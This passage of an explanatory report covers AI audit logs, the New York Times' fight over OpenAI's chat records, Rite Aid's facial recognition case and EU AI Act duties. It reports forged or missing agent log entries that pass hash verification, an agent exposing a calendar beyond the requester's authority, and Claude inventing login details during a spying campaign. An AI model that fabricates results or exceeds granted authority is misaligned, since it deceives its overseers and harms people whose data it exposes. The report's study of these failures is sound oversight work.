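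A hash chain also does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and made the program that runs the agent write false records. In 14 runs the program left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

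They also found gaps that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls at once to SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, the program rejected the message and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, 19 of 28 records from one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, yet looked complete. Such gaps were much rarer in the other programs. Across 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

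Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models which copies were genuine. A model from Anthropic flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, while the human panel flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers had refined their alterations until a strong model could not tell them from the originals side by side, so clumsier changes would presumably be easier to spot.

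In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, a researcher describes noticing on 4 July 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without recording the access in the customer's audit log. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft rated the flaw "important", fixed it on 17 August and chose not to notify customers. The OECD's entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), notes no reports of direct harm.

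When a provider fixes a flaw in a cloud service's audit log, it should tell customers, even though they have nothing to install. A company might have searched its July log to see whether a departing employee had used Copilot to open confidential files, found nothing and closed the matter. The fix would not add the missing entries, and without a warning the company would have no reason to look again.

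In a separate case, Datadog Security Labs found that some administrative actions in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not produce log entries, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged.

### Finding what a log leaves out

Zhao gives a simple proof that no analysis of an agent's own log can show that the log is complete. The proof compares two versions of the same month. In one, an agent sends three emails, all with permission. In the other, it also sends a fourth without permission and doesn't log it. The agent's log, including its hashes and signatures, is identical in both versions, so nobody who has only that log can tell which one happened.

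The remedy is a record that neither the agent nor its operators write. In Zhao's invented teaching example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao first restates this as a testable claim that every email with an attachment the agent sent outside the firm in March was covered by a permission that a signed-in person gave beforehand, naming the recipient and the attachment. An auditor then compares the agent's log with logs from the server that grants permissions and the gateway that all outgoing mail must pass through.

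One email went out after someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server had no permission for it. If the server's log is complete, that email alone disproves the claim. The gateway also showed four emails with attachments, while the agent's log had three, even though that log passed its hash and signature checks. The auditor could not tell who had sent the fourth because people and the agent could use the same account.

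One clear exception is enough to disprove such a claim, but to support it the auditor needs both an outside record that would have shown every exception and evidence that each logged action followed the policy. When a record is missing, Zhao wants auditors to report that the claim is undecidable and to name the record that would have settled it.

Dai and colleagues tested a similar idea on real agents. They kept a second log, outside the program that ran the agent, to record the agent's exchanges with the model and its actions. Comparing the two logs uncovered 64 of 66 alterations in one set of records, with no false alarms on 84 clean ones. They had fixed the comparison rules before those records existed, so they could not have tuned the rules to fit them.

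The retailer could do something similar with little equipment by having its website number each application as it arrives. If the website received 5,000 applications in March and the chatbot's log accounted for 4,988, the retailer could use the missing numbers to find the 12 it needs to investigate. The laboratory's usage records could provide another check, since the laboratory probably counts the calls it charges for. Neither check would reveal an applicant whom a manager turned away in the shop, because that person never reached the website or the model.

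### What agents add

If the chatbot starts booking interviews by itself, its log has to record its actions as well as its answers. A record that the agent "sent an email" is of little use without the recipient. Yet Zhao points out that a draft internet standard on agents' identities leaves such details out of its minimum audit fields.

The log also needs to show whose authority the agent was using. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides authority among the person making the request, the organisation deploying the agent, the main agent, any agents it directs, and the tools they use. Suppose an applicant asks why the manager is busy on Tuesday, and the agent reads out the manager's appointments. The agent was allowed to open the calendar, but the applicant was not. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem.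 A calendar log that showed only the agent's valid login would make the access look proper.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action. For an interview booking, they might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | Book applicant C-5582 with manager M-207 on Tuesday at 10:00 |
| Policy check | "Use free slots only", version 4: allowed |
| Human approval | M-207 approved at 15:02, with the request as displayed |
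| Execution | The exact command sent to the calendar |
| Effects | Interview created; no other meeting moved |
| Context | Hashes of the messages and files that the agent had read |
| Code | Versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation | Who asked the agent to act, and within what limits |

Logging the agent's proposed actions separately from those that ran helps an investigator decide whether the model or the software around it was at fault. The context field helps trace a prompt injection to the file that contained it.

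The eight fields exclude the model's written reasoning by design, because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Those reasons are sensible for a commercial product, but a log with only these fields would not have shown that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real target in the July incidents.

Accountability gets harder when agents from several companies work together. Suppose the chatbot asks a scheduling company's agent to arrange the interview, and that agent sends the applicant's phone number to the wrong shop. With the delegation field, the scheduling company's entry would contain the hash of the request in the chatbot's log, so an investigator could trace the request between the companies. A signed token would show what the chatbot had authorised. This works only if both companies keep compatible logs and agree to disclose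 them. Article 12 might not help, because a scheduling service is probably not a high-risk system on its own.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents' risks, in a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They conclude that developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects share responsibility, and that none of them can make agents trustworthy alone.

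### Whether the duties are too vague or too costly

Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording without identifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Under the standards, providers should choose which events to log according to risk and justify their choices. This approach is reasonable because the law covers both lifts and hiring chatbots. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so a long fixed list would soon be out of date.

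This approach is weak because the provider chooses the evidence that others may later use against it. The software firm could decide that a manager opening a conversation is not a relevant event. It would have to justify that decision in its technical documentation, but under the amended Act, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that outside bodies assess before sale. A regulator might not see the justification until after someone complained.

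Legislators accepted part of the complaint about cost when they delayed the rules. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft also warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. But judging by the figures above, storage and hash chains cost little even at a million calls a day. Most of the expense is staff time, which is hardest on small providers. Vague rules add to it because each firm has to work out and defend its own list of events to log.

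A short compulsory list for hiring, like the one for biometric identification, would therefore help with both complaints. It could require the versions of the model and its instructions, the recommendation, the manager's decision and a separate count of applications kept by the deployer. A small firm could build such a log without hiring a consultant to work out what counts as an "event".

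## The court dispute over OpenAI's chat logs

The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months. In May 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep a far larger set of records with no end date, including conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for training its models on their articles, and they wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated those articles to users. The best evidence was in the chats, but OpenAI objected that they came from people who had nothing to do with the case.

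### What AI companies ordinarily keep

When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Business customers usually use an API, which lets their software send requests directly to the models, and OpenAI removes those requests and answers from its logs after 30 days. It can keep either kind of record longer for legal or security reasons. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" contract, under which OpenAI never logs their prompts or answers.

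The three largest American providers differ most in how they treat the general public. The terms below are from 2025, except for Anthropic's rule for Claude Fable 5, which dates from June 2026. The companies revise their terms often.

| | Public users' chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Business use through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if needed for legal or security reasons | 30 days, or nothing under zero data retention |
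| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Up to two years if flagged as breaking the rules | 30 days for Fable 5 |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours if the user turns history off | Up to three years if a person has reviewed them | 55 days, to detect abuse |

Anthropic keeps business customers' Fable 5 traffic, while OpenAI still serves GPT-6 Astra to some customers under contracts that forbid OpenAI from keeping their data. A hospital may well prefer OpenAI's arrangement, but OpenAI then has little to examine if someone misuses the hospital's account.

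### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its chat logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not told her whether it would take such steps without an order. So on 13 May Wang's *Order* (2025) required the company to keep all chat logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

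The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. If the software firm with the hiring chatbot had used OpenAI's API without such an agreement, OpenAI would have had to keep the applicants' conversations indefinitely, even if the firm had promised to delete them.

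Two weeks later, Wang told a hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In June, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference is plausible, which is enough to justify keeping evidence while someone checks. But people also delete chats about their health or their marriage, and the court had no data on how many chats were deleted for each reason.

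The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains that the publishers had named, many of them apparently minor news sites.

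### The order to hand over 20 million chats

By then the two sides were fighting over a different set of chats. The publishers had first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI offered instead to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations.

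The publishers accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) replied that it had agreed to create a sample for searching, and that the parties had not yet discussed which chats it would hand over. Wang wondered why OpenAI would remove identifying details from 20 million conversations if it never meant to hand them over. OpenAI answered that it always does this before analysing its users' chats, which is a reasonable explanation.

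OpenAI's proposed search relied partly on n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in a known text. For the rest of the sample, software would sort the chats by subject and report totals. The publishers estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of chats related to their content, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample. OpenAI questioned why the publishers' lawyers needed the rest.

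In their letter to Wang (News Plaintiffs, 2025), the publishers denied that they had conceded the rest was irrelevant. They pointed to OpenAI's own research, which suggested that 14% to 24% of users looked for information on subjects such as current events, products and recipes. They called the privacy objection a pretext. Matching would also miss answers that summarise an article in new words, which the publishers wanted as evidence because such answers may replace a visit to the newspaper.

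In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court reasoned that even chats unrelated to the news could support OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Stein thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access adequately protected users. He also found that no legal authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method.

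The publishers had good reason not to let OpenAI run the only search, since they could not have checked what it missed. But to learn what people use ChatGPT for, they could have read a random 10,000 of the 20 million chats, which would have given the share of news-related chats to within about one percentage point. To find copied text, their experts could have supervised an automated search of the full sample and read only the chats it flagged. This would have exposed far fewer strangers' conversations, though the parties would have argued more about the search.

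OpenAI delivered the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation by Wang's estimate. She called it "unusable", and a less heavily redacted version followed in January. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI copyright cases, reported that she ordered two more sets in March, of 78 million and 10 million logs. These logs predate OpenAI's filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they were a better place to look for copying.

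### What the chats revealed

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary of an October brief. OpenAI takes this as evidence that ChatGPT rarely repeats articles. At that rate, every 10 billion chats would contain about 12,000 verbatim outputs, and OpenAI holds tens of billions of chats. The count of 24 also leaves out close paraphrase. The full brief is under seal, so readers outside the case cannot see what the expert counted as verbatim.

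The publishers say the sample is skewed. In a July motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued. They say it also replaced over a million chats in the sample because it had kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that this left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched news articles from the web to answer a question.

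The replacements alone probably don't explain the low count. To contain another 24 verbatim outputs, the million deleted chats would have needed about 20 times the rate found in the rest. The older deletions are harder to assess, because nobody can sample them now. The court ordered an estimate of what deletion had destroyed, but the result is redacted in the public version of the motion.

The motion's most serious charge is that OpenAI told the court for two years that it couldn't readily search its logs when it could. The evidence for this is also largely blacked out. Wang had already found in March that the company's witness was not properly prepared and that the pattern of objections had frustrated the questioning. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly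 false". In its August response, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

In September the parties asked Stein to decide, without a trial, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. He accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. He had not yet taken up the question when Hendrix (2026) described the case five days later in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

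### A spying campaign found in the records

There are reasons to keep chats besides lawsuits. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a few of them. They had split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm.

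A filter that judged each request alone would have had trouble detecting this, and a company can examine the requests together only if it has kept them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts as it identified them and notified victims. It estimated from the records that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, and found that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery.

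Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. Anthropic did not name the victims, publish the transcripts, or release the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams use to look for the same attacker. It had reasons to withhold some of this, but nobody else could test the 80% to 90% estimate or the attribution to China.

Storing logs for 30 days would cover a ten-day investigation, but not the seven months Anthropic took to notice its earliest testing incident. A company that reads its logs promptly can therefore justify deleting them sooner.

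### What can go wrong with stored chats

People ask chatbots about their debts, symptoms and immigration status. OpenAI told the court that its process for removing identities strips out names, contact information and similar identifiers but leaves such details in. What remains can still identify someone. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two reporters identified one of them. OpenAI's lawyers noted that the reporters worked for the New York Times, and complained that Wang had protected the Times's own chatbot logs from disclosure.

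Some critics say OpenAI's data collection undermines its privacy argument. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a firm that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". The criticism is only partly fair, because many users want to return to old conversations. It is fairer when a company keeps chats for its own purposes.

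Stored chats can also be stolen. At Paradox.ai, a weak password let outsiders reach them. OpenAI says it is working on encryption that would make chats unreadable even to its own staff. This would protect users from thieves and lawyers, but investigators could no longer use the chats to reconstruct a campaign like the one Anthropic found.

Companies can also reuse stored chats. OpenAI replays old conversations to test new models, which many users would probably accept, but they may not accept a sale of their chats. The companion-chatbot company Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. When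 it announced the result, Character.AI said that the service would keep running and that user data would transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

A buyer that keeps the service running needs the chats, so a sale to it is less alarming than a sale to an advertiser. Still, adults who confided in a Character.AI companion had chosen to trust Character.AI, not the buyer. Any chats the company had already deleted could not have been included in the sale.

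### Data minimisation and the duty to log

The data minimisation rule in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation rule forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. People can also ask a company to erase their data, though it may refuse where EU or national law obliges it to keep the data, or where it needs the data for a legal claim.

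These rules can coexist with the AI Act's logging duty, because a duty under EU law is a lawful reason to keep a log. But that duty does not justify keeping everything. The firm with the hiring chatbot should be able to give a purpose for each field it logs. For instance, it needs the model version to investigate a complaint about bias, but it hardly needs the applicant's home address in the same entry. When a field's purpose ends, the firm should delete that field, even if it keeps the rest of the entry.

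The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only the law of the EU and its member states, so keeping data under an American court order is harder to justify. This probably explains why the October 2025 agreement ended the requirement to keep European data, although the document contains no explanation. Until then, OpenAI had also kept Europeans' deleted chats, saying it had to follow the law while it fought the order.

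### Ways of keeping less

Restricting access is the easiest protection to add. OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system open only to a small, audited legal and security team, and it let the publishers' representatives see the 20 million chats only under tight controls. These restrictions reduce casual snooping and leaks, but they don't prevent another court order from reaching the records, which still exist.

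A company can instead store only references to the content, like the hash that replaces the CV in the hiring chatbot's log. References help answer questions about who did what and when, but they are of little use in a dispute about what the text said, because nobody can search the missing text for a newspaper article or learn what a chatbot told a distressed teenager.

Analysis that yields only totals exposes the fewest people. In May 2025, Wang told the parties to study OpenAI's API logs through classifiers and other information that left out the content. Totals work well for common things, such as the share of chats about cooking, but not for rare ones. Even a classifier that wrongly flagged only 1% of chats would flag about 200,000 by mistake, along with the 1,200 or fewer that the publishers expected to find. Someone would have to read the flagged chats to tell them apart, which would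 again expose users' conversations.

Short retention with a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting particular records once a dispute begins, is the best general rule of the four. Most chats are still deleted on schedule, while those relevant to the dispute are kept. The hold has to start early, because it cannot recover deleted chats, and it has to be narrow enough that unrelated users' chats still expire. The Times asked OpenAI to preserve relevant records in January 2024, and the two sides were still arguing about what that required 16 months later, when Wang ordered the company to keep everything. The list of domains they agreed on in October 2025 was far narrower. It would have missed the chats of an ordinary reader using ChatGPT to get round a paywall, but a similar list, together with a random sample of deleted chats, might have made the blanket order unnecessary.

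## Rite Aid's facial recognition and the EU rules on instructions for deployers

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, of using facial recognition without reasonable precautions. The company kept photographs of suspected shoplifters indefinitely but kept few records of whether the system identified them correctly. In the EU AI Act's terms, Rite Aid was a deployer, and the two firms that supplied the system were providers. The suppliers made no promises about the system's accuracy, and Rite Aid ignored much of what it knew on the subject.

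Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them. Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023) reports that the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops, and that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. According to NCJA's *Rite Aid Barred from Using Facial Recognition After Profiling Likely Shoplifters*, the FTC said Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of shops from October 2012 to July 2020. That is a limited number for a chain with more than 2,000 shops, but nearly eight years is unusually long for a pilot. Many of the FTC's figures come from Rite Aid's own records, which makes them harder to dispute.

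### How the shops used the system

The FTC's (2023) complaint describes a watchlist of people whom Rite Aid suspected of theft or other misconduct. Their photographs came from security cameras, employees' phones and sometimes driving licences. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people.

Cameras photographed customers as they came in, and software compared each face with the list. The software gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, employees received an alert on their phones with both photographs and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alert generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong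 match from a marginal one. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and ordered staff not to reveal it.

A long watchlist produces many false matches even if the software is good. Suppose the software wrongly matches a stranger to an entry once in a million comparisons. With 20,000 entries, an innocent customer has about a 2% chance of setting off an alert. A shop with 1,000 customers a day would get about 20 false alerts a day, so if one shoplifter on the list came in and was matched, 20 of the 21 alerts would be wrong. With only 200 local entries, the shop would get a false alert about once every five days.

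Rite Aid's system matched customers with entries from all over the country. Between December 2019 and July 2020, over 5,000 alerts came from shops more than 100 miles from the one that had created the entry. More than 2,000 alerts placed the same person in distant cities within an implausibly short time. One entry set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops. A photograph that staff added in the Bronx in May 2020 produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the company's total for that period. Almost all of these alerts were in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and it was always "Bad Match".

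Employees acted on many of the false alerts. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another they called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her with a photograph of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees could have caught that mistake in seconds by comparing the two photographs, so the human check had failed too.

The errors probably affected some groups more than others. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and so were alerts for entries with women's names. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops where it chose to install facial recognition were in other areas, so a shop in one of those other areas was about six times as likely to have it. According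 to the FTC, many facial recognition systems wrongly match Black and Asian people more often than white people, and make more errors with women than with men. Rite Aid never checked its own system for such differences.

### What Rite Aid knew and did not check

In its contract, the first supplier gave "no representations or warranties" about accuracy and refused responsibility for any misidentification. At least some of its alerts also included a statement that the "entire risk" lay with the user. The second supplier's alerts included the words "PROBABLE match" and ended with "Discretion is advised."

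According to the FTC, Rite Aid asked neither supplier for test results. The company tried the first system in a few shops before expanding, but did not measure its false-match rate there. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

Rite Aid knew that photo quality mattered. Its first supplier had told it that an entry without a good photo "is not useful", and its own policy required even lighting, both ears visible and no glasses. Staff regularly added photos that broke these rules. One employee told a supplier that most images from the shops' cameras were inadequate, partly because many thefts happened at night, when the cameras worked worst. An executive reported that one entry, which carried an instruction to contact the police, had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day staff added it.

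Rite Aid's policy also called for one to two hours of training, but the company almost never checked that employees had received it. The training material explained how to use the app and barely mentioned false matches. After alerts with instructions to observe someone or offer customer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. Employees were also supposed to call out the suspect's name before asking anyone to leave, but most entries had no name.

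Rite Aid's first facial recognition system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second did, and policy required employees to record this for every alert, but they entered no result for about two thirds of them. Rite Aid therefore could not calculate a reliable error rate. The remaining third still included thousands of false matches, which should have prompted an investigation.

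### What the order requires

A federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on 23 February 2024. It bans facial recognition in Rite Aid's shops and on its retail websites for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the photographs and videos, along with any data or algorithms derived from them. It also had to instruct other companies that had received the material to delete it.

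The order sets conditions for facial recognition after the ban, and for other automated biometric surveillance, such as systems that recognise people by voice or gait. Rite Aid must:

- test a system before use and every year, in conditions like those in its shops, and check whether error rates differ by race, sex, age or disability
- train operators every year, including on people's tendency to trust a machine's answer
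- record whether each result was wrong and what employees did about it
- review the watchlist every month and remove any sample linked to two or more wrong results
- notify people when it adds them to the list or takes harmful action against them, with exceptions for safety, and investigate complaints
- stop using a system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate, or cannot remove a substantial risk to customers.

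Under the monthly review, the Bronx photograph would have stayed in use for about a month instead of producing alerts into July, if employees had recorded the bad matches. Suppliers must also agree by contract to give Rite Aid the information it needs to assess a system, the opposite of the first supplier's disclaimer. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so the programme was probably never seriously tested.

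### What better instructions would have changed

From December 2027, the EU will require suppliers like Rite Aid's to provide instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must contain. European data protection law would probably have stopped much of what Rite Aid did, but the facts of the case are still a good test of the list.

| What the instructions must cover | What Rite Aid's suppliers could have written | Would it have helped? |
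|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | A number for reporting false matches | No, Rite Aid was already in touch with them |
| Intended purpose | Matching customers with a short, local watchlist | Perhaps, by ruling out a national list |
| Tested accuracy and what affects it | False alerts per 1,000 customers at each threshold | Yes, Rite Aid had no figure at all |
| Known risks, including from foreseeable misuse | Staff may accuse or search innocent people | Perhaps, since Rite Aid's presentation missed this risk |
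| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | False-match rates by race and sex | Yes, if anyone had acted on them |
| Input data, when appropriate | Minimum quality for photographs | No, Rite Aid had such a rule and broke it |
| How to explain and interpret results, where applicable | What a low score means | Yes, if alerts had shown the score |
| Changes planned in advance | Accuracy of the next version | No |
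| Human oversight | Compare the photographs and check identification | A little, but staff often went beyond milder instructions |
| Hardware, lifetime and maintenance | Cameras that work in poor light | Perhaps |
| How to collect and read the logs, where relevant | How to record each outcome | Only with the first system, which lacked the feature |

The requirement to state accuracy would have made the most difference. A provider has to give the level of accuracy against which it tested the system, so it must have tested it. A disclaimer of "no representations or warranties" would not meet that requirement. A manager who had read that each shop should expect 20 false alerts a day would have found it harder to recommend using the system in more shops.

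Even if the supplier had honestly reported the system's accuracy, the figure would have been too high for Rite Aid, because the supplier would have measured it with its own photographs, while Rite Aid used blurred and badly lit ones. The FTC's order addresses this problem better than Article 13 does, because it requires the company to test the system in the conditions of its own shops.

Better instructions would not have prevented the other failures. Rite Aid already had rules on photographs, training, recording outcomes and responding to alerts, but employees broke them and managers knew. A supplier could have done more through design, for example by making the software reject blurred photographs or suspend an entry after its second bad match.

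### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to ensure they follow the instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system in operation and, if they control the input data, ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and promptly tell the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

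Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. If a deployer uses a system from the high-risk list, which includes hiring systems, to help make decisions about people, it must tell them. Rite Aid used its system secretly, with untrained operators and poor photographs, and each of these failings would probably have breached Article 26.

The article requires a deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", but it does not expressly require the deployer to measure the system's error rate or record the outcome of each alert. A provider that writes instructions with little detail therefore also reduces what its customer has to monitor. The separate duty to keep logs does not solve this problem, because a log can show that the system sent an alert without showing whether the alert was correct.

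Some deployers also take on the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer with 300 shops pays for an office assistant that summarises documents, and someone at headquarters sets it up to rank CVs, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the risks, test the system and write the technical documentation, even if none of its staff know how to do this.

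Since July 2026 the Act has set out the help that the original provider owes in this situation, including information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. That exemption is reasonable for a firm that only meant to sell a summarising tool. But one sentence in the terms of sale can also leave the retailer with all the duties and no help, even if the firm knows that many customers use its product to rank CVs.

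The law is less clear if the retailer uses the hiring chatbot, unchanged, to decide on promotions. The chatbot is already high-risk, so the rule on changed purpose does not seem to apply. The new use might count as a substantial modification or only as a breach of the instructions.

The European Commission planned to clarify such points in 2026. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, responsibilities along the supply chain and substantial modification. In May the Commission published draft guidelines on the more basic question of which systems count as high-risk. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the draft came out more than three months after the guidelines were due and that it was unclear when a final version would follow.

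The European standard that corresponds to Article 13, prEN 18229-2, is also unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed it as under development in July, along with a companion standard on human oversight. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems* (2026) still called it a draft on 3 November. CEN-CENELEC intend it mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it is unlikely to give deployers much direct help.

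### Instructions for the hiring chatbot

The software firm can write useful instructions without waiting for the standard. Here is a shortened version with invented figures.

> The chatbot recommends whom to interview for sales and stockroom jobs. Applicants must be able to write in English. We tested it on 4,000 past applications. Recruiters had judged 1,600 of the applicants suitable, and the chatbot recommended against 116 of those (7%). The rate was 7% for both women and men, but 11% for people who wrote in short or ungrammatical sentences and 6% for everyone else. For people over 50 it was 10%, give or take 5 points, because we tested only 150 of them. The chatbot recommends an interview for applicants who score 60 points or more. Do not change this threshold, because our error rates apply only to 60. A manager must read the conversation before rejecting anyone. Do not use the chatbot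 for management jobs, promotions or dismissals, for applicants under 18, or to reject people automatically. Each month, ask a recruiter who has not seen the scores to judge 100 randomly chosen applicants whom the chatbot recommended against. In our tests, 5 or 6 in 100 were suitable. If the recruiter finds 10 or more, stop using the recommendations and telephone us that day.

A vague version might look like this:

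> The chatbot uses advanced AI to support fair and efficient hiring. Results may vary. Users should exercise appropriate judgment and comply with all applicable laws. The provider accepts no responsibility for employment decisions.

The vague version contains nothing false, but a manager could not violate it or learn anything from it. With the first version, the retailer knows which applicants need extra care and has a number to check.

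The stop condition's limit of 10 wrong rejections a month is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the chatbot keeps wrongly rejecting people at the tested rate, about 5.5 in 100, chance alone will produce 10 or more wrong rejections in about one month in 20. If the rate doubles to 11 in 100, the check will detect it in about two months in three. A limit of 13 would cause far fewer false alarms but would detect the doubling in less than one month in three. The recruiter must not see the scores, because someone who trusts the chatbot will tend to agree with it.

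A manager can still reject people without reading anything, so the inactive reject button suggested earlier is more reliable than the sentence in the instructions.

### When the maker cannot foresee every use

The laboratory that built the chatbot's language model cannot write instructions like these, because customers use the model to write poems, check contracts and screen applicants, and the laboratory has no error rates for most of those tasks. It provides three other kinds of guidance.

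| Guidance | What the software firm learns from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Whether it may use the model for hiring, and on what conditions | How well the model screens applicants |
| Developer documentation | How to connect to the model, write its standing instructions and handle refusals | Usually, anything specific to hiring |
| Information for downstream providers under Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act | The model's intended tasks, the systems it suits, its input and output formats, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data | Results for the firm's own applicants |

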